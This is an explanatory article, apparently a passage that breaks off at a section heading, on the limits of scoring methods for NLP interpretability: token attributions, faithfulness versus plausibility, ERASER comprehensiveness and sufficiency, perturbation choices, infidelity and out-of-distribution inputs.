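# Limits of Evaluation Methods for Interpretability in NLP

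## What an explanation claims and how it is scored

Interpretability research in natural language processing (NLP) tries to explain why a language model, a neural network that reads or writes text, produced a particular output. The model computes its output through a very large number of arithmetic operations, none of them labeled in plain words. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, which take a model and an input and return an account of why the model gave its output. Different methods often return different accounts of the same output, so the field also needs a way to tell better accounts from worse ones. It mostly uses numerical scores, and researchers have disputed whether those scores track the quality of an explanation for about as long as the scores have existed.

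Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three common forms of explanation: highlights, which mark the parts of the input that mattered; free-text explanations; and chains of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. Most work on scoring concerns highlights, which usually take the form of token attributions.

### What a token attribution contains

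A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads text. For an input of $n$ tokens, a token attribution is a list of $n$ numbers,

$$\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n), \qquad a_i \in \mathbb{R},$$

where $a_i$ estimates how important token $i$ was to the prediction. On screen the list usually becomes a heat map, with stronger colour on the tokens that have larger numbers. The format leaves open what "important" means, and each of the main methods fills that in differently.

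Leave-one-out, or occlusion, deletes or masks one token, runs the model again, and takes the change in output as that token's importance. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied this to sentiment models and found that some words get negative scores. Removing "bonehead", for example, made the model better at recognising "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" as praise. The method can underrate redundant words. In "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", an example from *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022), deleting any one adjective leaves two others to support the prediction, so all three can look unimportant.

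In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the input with random subsets of the words removed and records the model's output on each. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and limiting how many words the linear model can use. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

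SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Add the tokens one at a time in some order, note how far the prediction moves when token $i$ arrives, and average that movement over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is the full set of tokens and $f(S)$ the prediction when the model has only the tokens in $S$. Most models cannot accept an input with arbitrary gaps, so Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, estimate $f(S)$ by averaging the prediction over values that the missing parts might have had.

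Integrated gradients works on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents its tokens. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any input (for text, embeddings of all zeros), move in a straight line to the real input $x$, and add up along the way how steeply the output $F$ responds to each coordinate:

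$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The attributions then sum exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, so the method accounts for the whole difference between the input and the baseline.

Many language models produce attention weights as they run, so obtaining them takes no extra computation. The weights form a distribution over the input that determines how much each position contributes to the next step. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) plotted them to show which English words lined up with which French ones, and later papers often presented them as a measure of importance. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) disputed that interpretation because quite different attention patterns could yield equivalent predictions.

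A small example from Sundararajan and colleagues suggests that integrated gradients, the Shapley value and leave-one-out don't all measure the same quantity. The model returns the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Both numbers are 0 at the baseline. In the actual input the first is 1 and the second is 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole rise to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each variable one half, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. Leave-one-out, with zero as the replacement, would give each variable a full 1, because resetting either one brings the minimum back to zero. Even though the function is fully known, it is hard to say what further fact about it would settle which attribution is the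 right explanation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Most later work relies on this distinction. Many authors had conflated the two, although an explanation can easily have one without the other.

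Ribeiro and colleagues describe an explanation that was unconvincing but probably accurate. Their classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. For one post, LIME attributed the prediction to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" class. A reader who expected religious terms would call this a bad explanation, even though the fault was in the classifier.

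For the opposite case, Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error, but the highlights would have no connection to how the model decided. Better user performance is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. They worried that a judge who reads a convincing explanation of a model's reoffending forecast, and believes it shows how the model reached it, may be worse off than a judge with no explanation.

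Nobody can resolve such cases by looking up the correct answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. For the same reason, they reject using words marked by human annotators as a standard of faithfulness. Zhou and Shah call the evaluation problem "fundamentally ill-posed" on similar grounds. A researcher with the model's weights can trace every multiplication, but there is no agreed way to translate that arithmetic into statements like "it relied on the word *great*", which explanations could be checked against. Newer models have the same problem. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) states that no gold metric for faithfulness exists without a ground truth for the model's reasoning, and treats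 the existing metrics as proxies.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

A proxy needs a premise that connects it to what it stands for. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the faithfulness tests then in use and found three such premises, usually unstated.

The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, researchers can test an explanation method by training a second model to copy the first one's predictions. If the method explains the two models differently, that counts against it. Sundararajan and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar axiom, under which two networks with equal outputs on all inputs must receive identical attributions. The assumption is doubtful as a claim about reasoning, because two programs can sort every list into the same order using quite different procedures, and faithful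 explanations of them should differ.

The prediction assumption holds that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. Researchers who rely on it alter a sentence slightly, check that the output is unchanged, and expect the explanation to stay the same too. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that an unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, because a binary classifier that reasoned at random would still repeat its label half the time. If the explanation changes but the label does not, the explanation method may be faulty, or it may have correctly detected a change in the model's reasoning.

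Removal tests, which account for most scoring of token attributions, depend on the linearity assumption that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others and that the parts contribute independently. Even ordinary negation is hard to reconcile with independence, since neither word in "not bad" makes its contribution alone. Jacovi and Goldberg report the assumption because the literature uses it, but they note that it has drawn justified criticism and that they do not necessarily endorse it.

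They also thought the field was asking whether methods are faithful, when the answer would always be no. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and a critic can always find some input where the two diverge. They proposed asking instead how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Answering that requires a numerical score rather than a yes or no.

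### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The numbers most researchers use come from the ERASER benchmark (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning), which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled from seven existing datasets, among them film reviews, fact-checking claims and reports of medical trials. Their word for the highlighted part of an input is a rationale. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that model $m$ assigns to class $j$ on input $x$, where $j$ is the class the model predicted on the full input, and $r$ for the rationale. Then

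$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j,$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted tokens are removed. A high value is considered good, on the reasoning that the model must have needed them. Sufficiency is the drop in confidence when only the highlighted tokens are kept. A low value is considered good because it means the rationale alone was nearly enough. A more sufficient rationale therefore has a lower sufficiency score, and this awkward naming has led some later authors to reverse the sign.

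Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, are among those who reverse it, and they give an example small enough to work by hand. The input is "I like this movie. The acting is great." and the model is 0.7 confident that the review is positive. The explanation highlights "like" and "acting is great." Without those words the model sees "I this movie. The", and its confidence in "positive" is 0.4. With only those words its confidence is 0.8. In ERASER's convention:

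$$\text{comprehensiveness} = 0.7 - 0.4 = 0.3$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = 0.7 - 0.8 = -0.1$$

The sufficiency score is negative because the model was more confident on the four highlighted words than on the whole review, which by this measure is better than merely preserving the prediction. Hsia and colleagues print the same result as 0.1. Because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, the original confidence of 0.7 means that comprehensiveness cannot exceed 0.7 here and sufficiency cannot fall below −0.3. The example comes from a demonstration that a wrapper around the model can push both scores to those limits without changing any prediction on ordinary text.

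The two formulas expect a definite set of highlighted words, and a token attribution supplies a ranking. Somebody has to choose where to cut. DeYoung and colleagues first cut at the average length of the rationales that human annotators had marked in each dataset, which lets a human habit into a score meant to concern only the model. Their other solution avoids a single cut. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average fall in confidence as more and more of the top-ranked tokens disappear:

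$$\text{AOPC}_{\text{comp}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\bigl[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\bigr].$$

Here $r_k$ contains the tokens up to and including step $k$. ERASER uses five steps: the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Percentages suit these datasets because their average input length ranges from 16 to 4,761 tokens. Sufficiency uses $m(r_k)_j$ in place of $m(x \setminus r_k)_j$. On the natural reading of the formula, $k = 0$ is the untouched input, which adds nothing to the comprehensiveness sum but still counts in the denominator. If the film review had a single step consisting of its four highlighted words, its AOPC comprehensiveness would be $(0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.15$, half the figure above, even though the explanation and prediction are unchanged.

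To give these averages a point of reference, DeYoung and colleagues also scored a random baseline, in which the tokens get their importance by lot. On film reviews, with a model built on the BERT language model, they obtained:

| Source of the ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 |
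| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME scored highest on both faithfulness measures. Attention weights best matched the words that annotators had marked, so even in this first set of results the ranking by plausibility differed from the ranking by faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and preferred the term "results board" to "leaderboard".

*Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, nonetheless describes the two scores as widely adopted, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies both to six large language models, scoring the tokens of a prompt against a fixed response. Published versions of comprehensiveness differ in all three of the choices that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) identifies in any score of this type: which altered inputs to compare with the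 original, how to assess the model's response to them, and how to combine the results. Zhou and Shah delete tokens one by one until none is left and average over every step. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the top 10% to 50% of tokens. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) masks tokens instead of deleting them, stops at the top 5% on long inputs, and measures the fall in log-probability, which can exceed 1. Comprehensiveness values from different procedures are therefore not directly comparable.

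### From a change in output to a claim about reasoning

All of these variants share the principle, stated by Zhou and Shah, that changing an important feature should have a large effect on the prediction. In the film review, the experimenter observes that confidence in "positive" fell from 0.7 to 0.4 when four words were removed. The reader of the score wants to conclude that the model called the review positive because of those words. That conclusion is about what happened between input and output on the original review, whereas the experimenter observed only two inputs and their outputs.

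If the model chooses between only two classes, a probability of 0.4 for "positive" means that it gives "negative" 0.6 for the input "I this movie. The", which expresses no opinion about a film. Some of the fall in confidence may come from losing "great" and some from how the model handles broken sentences, and the subtraction does not separate the two. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem before ERASER existed. They turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish the side effects of altering the data from faults in the model or the attribution method.

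For explanations that models write themselves, *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) raises the related objection that a test using only outputs can show whether those outputs are consistent with one another, but not how the model produced them. Removal scores for highlighted words are also based only on outputs. Treating such a score as a measure of faithfulness means inferring how the model reached its answer on the original text from how its answer changed on a different text.

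## How the choice of perturbation decides which method wins

A removal score compares a text with an altered copy, but the formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency don't specify how to make the copy. To remove "great" from "The acting is great", an experimenter can delete it, replace it with a mask or padding symbol, or substitute another word that fits. "The acting is" is incomplete, while "The acting is good" is a complete sentence that expresses nearly the same opinion as the original. A sentiment model will probably lose less confidence on the second, regardless of how it processed the original.

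Researchers also differ over how much to remove. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) keeps ERASER's five steps. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses 10%, 20% and 50%, so it removes an average of more than five words from a 20-word sentence, compared with about three and a half under ERASER's steps. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) reports scores for removals of up to 100%. The unit removed also varies and may be a word piece, a whole word or a whole sentence. Removal can be hard, where a token is kept or removed according to its rank, or partial, where a token's score sets the chance that its information is kept.

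These choices would matter little if every reasonable combination put the explanation methods in the same order.

### A metric that is itself an attribution method

Ju and colleagues argue that the ranking of methods will change with the perturbation, because a removal test is itself an attribution method. Their version of AOPC modifies the top $k$% of tokens, for a single value of $k$, and averages the fall in confidence over many texts. For any one text, that fall is an importance score for the modified tokens as a group. If the test deletes just one token, the fall is that token's leave-one-out score. Ranking methods by this test then measures how closely each one agrees with leave-one-out, and no method can do better than leave-one-out itself, which by definition gives the top rank to the token whose deletion lowers confidence the most.

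The guarantee no longer holds when the test deletes several tokens together. In Zhou and Shah's sentence with three interchangeable adjectives, each adjective has a low leave-one-out score, although deleting all three would presumably change the prediction. The evaluation is therefore less circular at the settings people actually use, and how much the remaining circularity biases the results is an empirical question.

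Ju and colleagues tested it on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews with positive or negative labels, using a BERT classifier with 86.4% accuracy. They compared three attribution methods, each with a different replacement rule built into it:

- Leave-one-out (LOO) deletes the word.
- Marg uses BERT to estimate which words could stand in the same position, and averages the classifier's output over those candidates according to their likelihood.
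- HEDGE scores a span of words by replacing all the other words with padding and measuring how far the prediction then lies from the boundary between the classes.

The tests modified 20% of the words and summarised the result with AOPC and the area under the curve (AUC) of the predicted probability as words change. The arrows show whether a higher or lower score is better, and bold marks the winning method.

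| Method | AOPC, deletion ↑ | AUC, deletion ↓ | AOPC, word replacement ↑ | AUC, word replacement ↓ | AOPC, padding ↑ | AUC, padding ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | **0.541** | **0.526** | 0.378 | 0.666 | 0.935 | 0.896 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.588 | **0.391** | **0.617** | 0.928 | 0.874 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.638 | 0.324 | 0.702 | **0.978** | **0.984** |

Each method performs best under the perturbation rule most like the one it is built on. The deletion and word-replacement columns show this most clearly because they differ only in the filler. LOO wins both deletion tests and Marg wins both replacement tests, though Marg's lead in AOPC is only 0.013 and the table gives no error margins. The filler also affects AOPC more than the choice of method does. Switching from deletion to replacement lowers a method's AOPC by 0.086 to 0.163, whereas the widest gap between two methods under the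 same filler is 0.075. One likely reason for the lower values is that the words to which BERT assigns high probability often carry the same sentiment as the words they replace.

The padding columns are weaker evidence because Ju and colleagues changed both which words they removed and what they replaced them with. They padded the words that a method had ranked as unimportant, which is closer to a sufficiency test. They count higher values as better in both columns, which makes sense if the numbers measure confidence kept rather than confidence lost. In that case, HEDGE's 0.978 isn't on the same scale as LOO's 0.541. HEDGE might have won because of the padding or because the test kept important words instead of removing them.

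In this experiment's table, HEDGE comes last when evaluated with AOPC and deletion, the same test used in the paper that introduced it. Evidently, authors don't always choose a metric that favors their own method, even though they can.

Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using such tests to compare attribution methods. Their experiment, with one dataset, one model and three methods, supports a narrower conclusion. Whether LOO is better than Marg depends entirely on the filler, but LOO is better than HEDGE with both fillers and both summaries, as long as the test removes the important words.

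### Infidelity and its explicit perturbation

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, had already written the perturbation into the formula for a score. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input as a vector of numbers, $\Phi$ the attribution, and $I$ a random vector to subtract from the input, drawn from a distribution $\mu$ that the experimenter chooses. Then

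$$\text{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The product $I^{\top}\Phi$ is the change in output that the attribution predicts for this perturbation, and the part in square brackets is the actual change. Infidelity is the mean squared difference between the two, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness uses only the ranking of the tokens, or where the cut falls, but infidelity also tests the sizes of the attributions.

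The earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, shows what $\mu$ does. The two variables' contributions were 1 and 1 under leave-one-out, ½ and ½ under the Shapley value, and 1 and 0 under integrated gradients. Infidelity multiplies each attribution by the size of the perturbation, so to get $\Phi$ each contribution has to be divided by the value of its variable. Suppose the experimenter resets one variable to zero, choosing it by a coin toss. The output really falls by 1 either way. Leave-one-out predicts exactly that, the Shapley value predicts ½ and so has a squared error of 0.25, and integrated gradients is right about $x_1$ and wrong by 1 about $x_2$. Repeating the calculation for two other perturbations gives:

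| Perturbation | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset one variable to zero at random | **0** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Half the time reset both, otherwise one at random | 0.5 | **0.125** | 0.25 |
| Lower one variable at random by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ | $0.056\,\varepsilon^2$ | $0.139\,\varepsilon^2$ | **0** |

Each method wins under one of the perturbations, even though the function is fully known, because each perturbation measures something different. Resetting one variable measures what the output loses without it. Resetting both also tests how the credit adds up when the variables are removed together, and tiny changes measure the slope of the function at this point.

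Yeh and colleagues prove that the choice of perturbation determines which attributions have the lowest possible infidelity. If the perturbation sets single features to zero, the best attribution is occlusion. As the perturbation shrinks towards nothing, the best attribution approaches the gradient. A particular distribution over subsets of features makes the Shapley value optimal. If the only perturbation replaces the whole input with the baseline, all attributions whose contributions add up to the total change in output are equally good. In a check on images, SHAP had the lowest infidelity under its own perturbation. Yeh and colleagues also devised new perturbations and derived the best attribution for each. With a perturbation that removes square patches from CIFAR-10 images, their attribution had an infidelity of 2.27, against 5.78 for SHAP and about 16 for integrated gradients. They note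 that this is expected, since their attribution minimises infidelity.

Yeh and colleagues present these results as a unification, in which many apparently rival methods are the best answers to related questions. Ju and colleagues treat much the same fact as a trap. They disagree about whether there is any reason to prefer one $\mu$ to another, which the mathematics doesn't settle.

One experiment suggests that a well-chosen $\mu$ can be informative. Yeh and colleagues made images with a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained one model that relied on the picture and another that relied on the caption. Sixteen people looked at explanations and guessed which half the model had used. They were right 88% of the time with the attribution that minimised infidelity, 53% with integrated gradients and 47% with the plain gradient, and methods with lower infidelity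 generally led to better guesses. But the perturbation removed either the left or the right half of the image, and the experimenters designed it knowing that the model relied on one of those halves. Nobody has comparable knowledge about an ordinary classifier of reviews.

### Partial removal in models that write text

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) introduced soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which partly remove tokens, and *ReAGent* (2024) extended them to models that generate text. One motive was that sentences with whole words missing are unlike the training data. The soft metrics also use every token's score, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose where to cut off the ranking. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* describes the soft metrics as more robust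 than the hard ones.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, set out the procedure as follows. Every token has an attribution score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. In the sufficiency test, the token keeps its embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise becomes a vector of zeros. In the comprehensiveness test it keeps its embedding with probability $1 - s_i$. The experimenter measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token move, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Writing $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ for the distances in the two tests and $\Delta_0$ for the distance when the whole input becomes zeros,

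$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}.$$

The N is for "normalised", and higher is better for both, so soft sufficiency runs in the opposite direction to ERASER's sufficiency.

But the scores now determine how many tokens are removed as well as their order. If a method's scores are all below ½, doubling them doesn't change the ranking, but on average it doubles the number of tokens kept in the sufficiency test and removed in the comprehensiveness test. Huang and Chan measured the effect on IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their comparison included Value Zeroing, which zeroes a token's representation and measures the consequences, and their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention.

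| Method | Words kept, on average | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Random scores rank second of the eight methods compared on soft sufficiency, apparently because they leave so much of the review in place. On soft comprehensiveness they rank in the middle, with all the methods scoring very close together, so the distortion is clear for only one of the two metrics.

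Huang and Chan address this by fixing the average share of tokens kept, $\pi$, at the same value for every method. They raise each score to a power $\alpha$ and adjust $\alpha$ until the average score equals $\pi$. For example, if four tokens have scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, the test keeps 1.11 tokens on average. With $\alpha = ½$, the scores become 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so the test keeps 1.7 tokens on average, and the order of importance stays the same. Huang and Chan then repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

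With this control, random scores fall to last place on average soft sufficiency, both for Llama and for a Mistral model of similar size. On comprehensiveness, however, random scores still have a higher average than attention, Value Zeroing and *ReAGent*'s method on Llama, and for Mistral on SST-2 they beat all eight real methods. On SST-2 with Llama, most methods beat random scores in soft sufficiency only when $\pi$ is between about 0.5 and 0.65. Huang and Chan say it is unclear whether the model needs that much context to do the task or whether the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

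Grad-ELLM has the best average controlled comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead on Llama depends on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages. On BoolQ, removal often shifts the output further than zeroing the entire input does, and the scores exceed 2. Across the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM ranks fourth on average, behind Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method. Huang and Chan also tuned the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model on these same metrics, while most of the competing methods ran with default settings.

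Huang and Chan control one hidden setting well, but the winning method also depends on whether the model's attention is allowed to change. When the input changes, a language model redistributes its attention, so part of the measured effect comes from the model processing the remaining words differently. Huang and Chan repeated the tests with attention fixed at the pattern it had on the original text. On Llama, Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh of nine in comprehensiveness, and Value Zeroing took first place.

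### One filler in a recent evaluation

Current papers often report a single perturbation. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE, a framework for explaining answers that a model reaches over several sentences. The usual approach attributes each generated sentence directly to the prompt. CAGE also tracks how earlier generated sentences influenced later ones and passes that influence back to the prompt. It can be added to any attribution method, so Walker and Ewetz compared five methods with and without it.

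The faithfulness test used to evaluate CAGE replaces sentences in the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, in descending order of attribution, and measures the probability of the original answer as more sentences are replaced. Two metrics, RISE and MAS, summarise the resulting curve. CAGE improved the score in all 120 comparisons, across four models and three datasets.

All of these comparisons replaced sentences with end-of-sequence tokens. Two of the five underlying methods measure importance by making the same replacement, and two others use that token as the baseline for integrated gradients. Walker and Ewetz's ablations varied how CAGE normalises influence, but not the replacement rule. The results don't show what would happen if the sentences were deleted or replaced with other sentences.

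This weakens their main claim less than it might seem. They compare each method with and without CAGE, so any advantage from the filler applies to both versions. CAGE also helped *ReAGent*'s method, which uses substitutes from a separate language model. They also ran a test that removed nothing, in which they added irrelevant sentences to maths problems and checked whether the attribution covered the original sentences fairly evenly. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons.

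The same tables are weaker evidence for choosing among the five underlying methods. Without CAGE, on maths problems with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, integrated gradients covered the relevant sentences far better than direct sentence replacement did, at 0.582 against 0.230. On RISE, where lower is better, sentence replacement did slightly better, at 0.195 against 0.204. Ju and colleagues would predict a difference in this direction. But for the Llama model of the same size, the coverage test and RISE ranked the methods in almost the same order, so the filler can't be the only influence on the rankings.

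### Whether a fixed perturbation answers a definite question

A defender of removal tests can reply that a score is still meaningful if the paper states its perturbation, because the score then measures something definite about the model that other people can check. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* takes roughly this view. It shows that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank two explanations in the opposite order to one of the others, and it attributes this to the explanations, which don't come with a definite claim. Highlighted words can mean that the prediction depends on those words or that they are enough to support it. The judgement becomes determinate once the claim, the comparisons and the way of combining them are fixed.

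The reply is correct, and it identifies a legitimate use for attribution methods. The direct way to find out how removing tokens changes a prediction is to remove them and check, but that can be slow. In Huang and Chan's tests on Llama, Value Zeroing took about 45 seconds per film review, while Grad-ELLM took 0.32 seconds. A fast attribution that predicts the result of a slow experiment is useful, and a removal score is a fair measure of how well it does so.

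A faithfulness claim that specifies the perturbation is much narrower than the one papers usually make. "Grad-ELLM is more faithful" becomes "Grad-ELLM better identifies the tokens whose embeddings, when set to zero, move the output of this model". Anyone who wants to make the broader claim has to argue that zeroing embeddings is the right comparison for their purpose. Reporting the choice of perturbation doesn't justify it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions on the grounds that no attribution method is free of assumptions. A completed checklist would show readers which question a study answered, but they would still have to judge whether that question was worth asking.

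Some settings do narrow the choice. The main example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* is consumer credit in the United States, where a lender that turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons. A procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. Official guidance gives two other benchmarks as examples, the average for applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark and the average for all applicants. These references might well produce different reasons, but each is a person, or an average of people, whom the lender could have assessed.

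Text sometimes offers something similar. If a user pasted three documents into a prompt and wants to know whether the answer depended on the second, deleting that document is the natural test, because the user could have left it out. The alternative to a single word in a film review is harder to name. A reviewer who wrote "great" might have written "good" or "dreadful", or never mentioned the acting, and no rule or purpose determines which of these is the right comparison. An experimenter can at most try several fillers and trust only the rankings that hold under all of them, as LOO's lead over HEDGE did under deletion and word replacement. Even a stable ranking could be misleading if all the fillers share a fault, such as producing text that the model handles badly for reasons unrelated to the missing word.

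## What a score means when the model has never seen such inputs

Without its highlighted words, the film review from the first section reads "I this movie. The". The ordinary reviews used to train a sentiment model contain very little text like that, but the model still has to return a probability, and the removal score depends on it. Researchers call such a text an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the model's training data.

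When a test removes part of an input without retraining the model, confidence can fall because information is missing or because the input is unfamiliar, and the score is the same either way. The standard statement of this problem comes from image recognition. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test photograph with a constant value, and the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new copies of the network on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. Retraining recovered more than four fifths of the lost accuracy, so most of the information needed to classify the pictures had evidently survived. This suggests that the original network failed mainly because the altered pictures were unfamiliar.

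### An objection, and a stronger argument

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) say in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that this argument proves less than it appears to. For a single trained model, they consider the fall unambiguous, because the experimenter replaced part of the input and the output changed. Whether the model would have done better if it had been trained on such inputs is a question about a different model.

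One of Hooker and colleagues' own demonstrations supports the objection. They generated artificial data in which each example is a list $\mathbf{x}$ of 16 numbers with a label $y$:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0).$$

Here $z$ is the signal, $\eta$ is a random disturbance shared by all 16 numbers, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is a little independent noise, and $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ are fixed vectors. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four of the numbers contain signal. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the numbers in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve that contain no signal. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly. This made a wrong ranking look good, so they counted it as a failure of the test. With retraining, accuracy held until they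 began removing the informative numbers.

But the fitted model does use the other twelve numbers. They contain the disturbance, so the model can use them to cancel it out. Given plenty of data, least squares gives number $i$ a weight proportional to

$$a_i - d_i\,\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{|\mathbf{d}|^2 + 0.01},$$

which is generally not zero even where $a_i$ is. The quick drop without retraining therefore reflected a real dependence in the fitted model. Retraining hid it, because a new model can cancel the disturbance with the four numbers that are left. The test with retraining was right about the data and the test without it was right about the model.

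Hase and colleagues still think unfamiliar inputs are a problem, but for a different reason. They suggest that people expect an explanation of a model to reflect what it learned from data. The model has learned nothing about inputs unlike any in its training data, so its response to them depends heavily on its random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. It also depends heavily on what they call the model prior, the tendencies built in by the model's design and training settings. A score computed from that response therefore largely reflects the seed and the prior rather than what the model learned. They call this mismatch with people's expectations social misalignment, a term borrowed from Jacovi and Goldberg.

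Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary. Removing the only word in an input means replacing it with the mask token, so every altered input is the same lone mask. The dictionary contains no masks, and although BERT was pretrained to predict masked words, it was never trained to connect a mask with a sentiment. Two training runs that differ only in their seed might both give "great" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one run gives the mask 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9, the comprehensiveness of "great" is 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second, although both models could agree on every word in the dictionary.

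The argument depends on a claim about what readers expect, which Hase and colleagues make without surveying any readers. A score on text with missing words would suit an engineer who wants to know how a deployed classifier handles such text, even if the random seed affected the score. But most papers that report these scores don't limit their claims to that use, and for their readers the argument seems sound.

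### How unfamiliar each replacement rule makes the text

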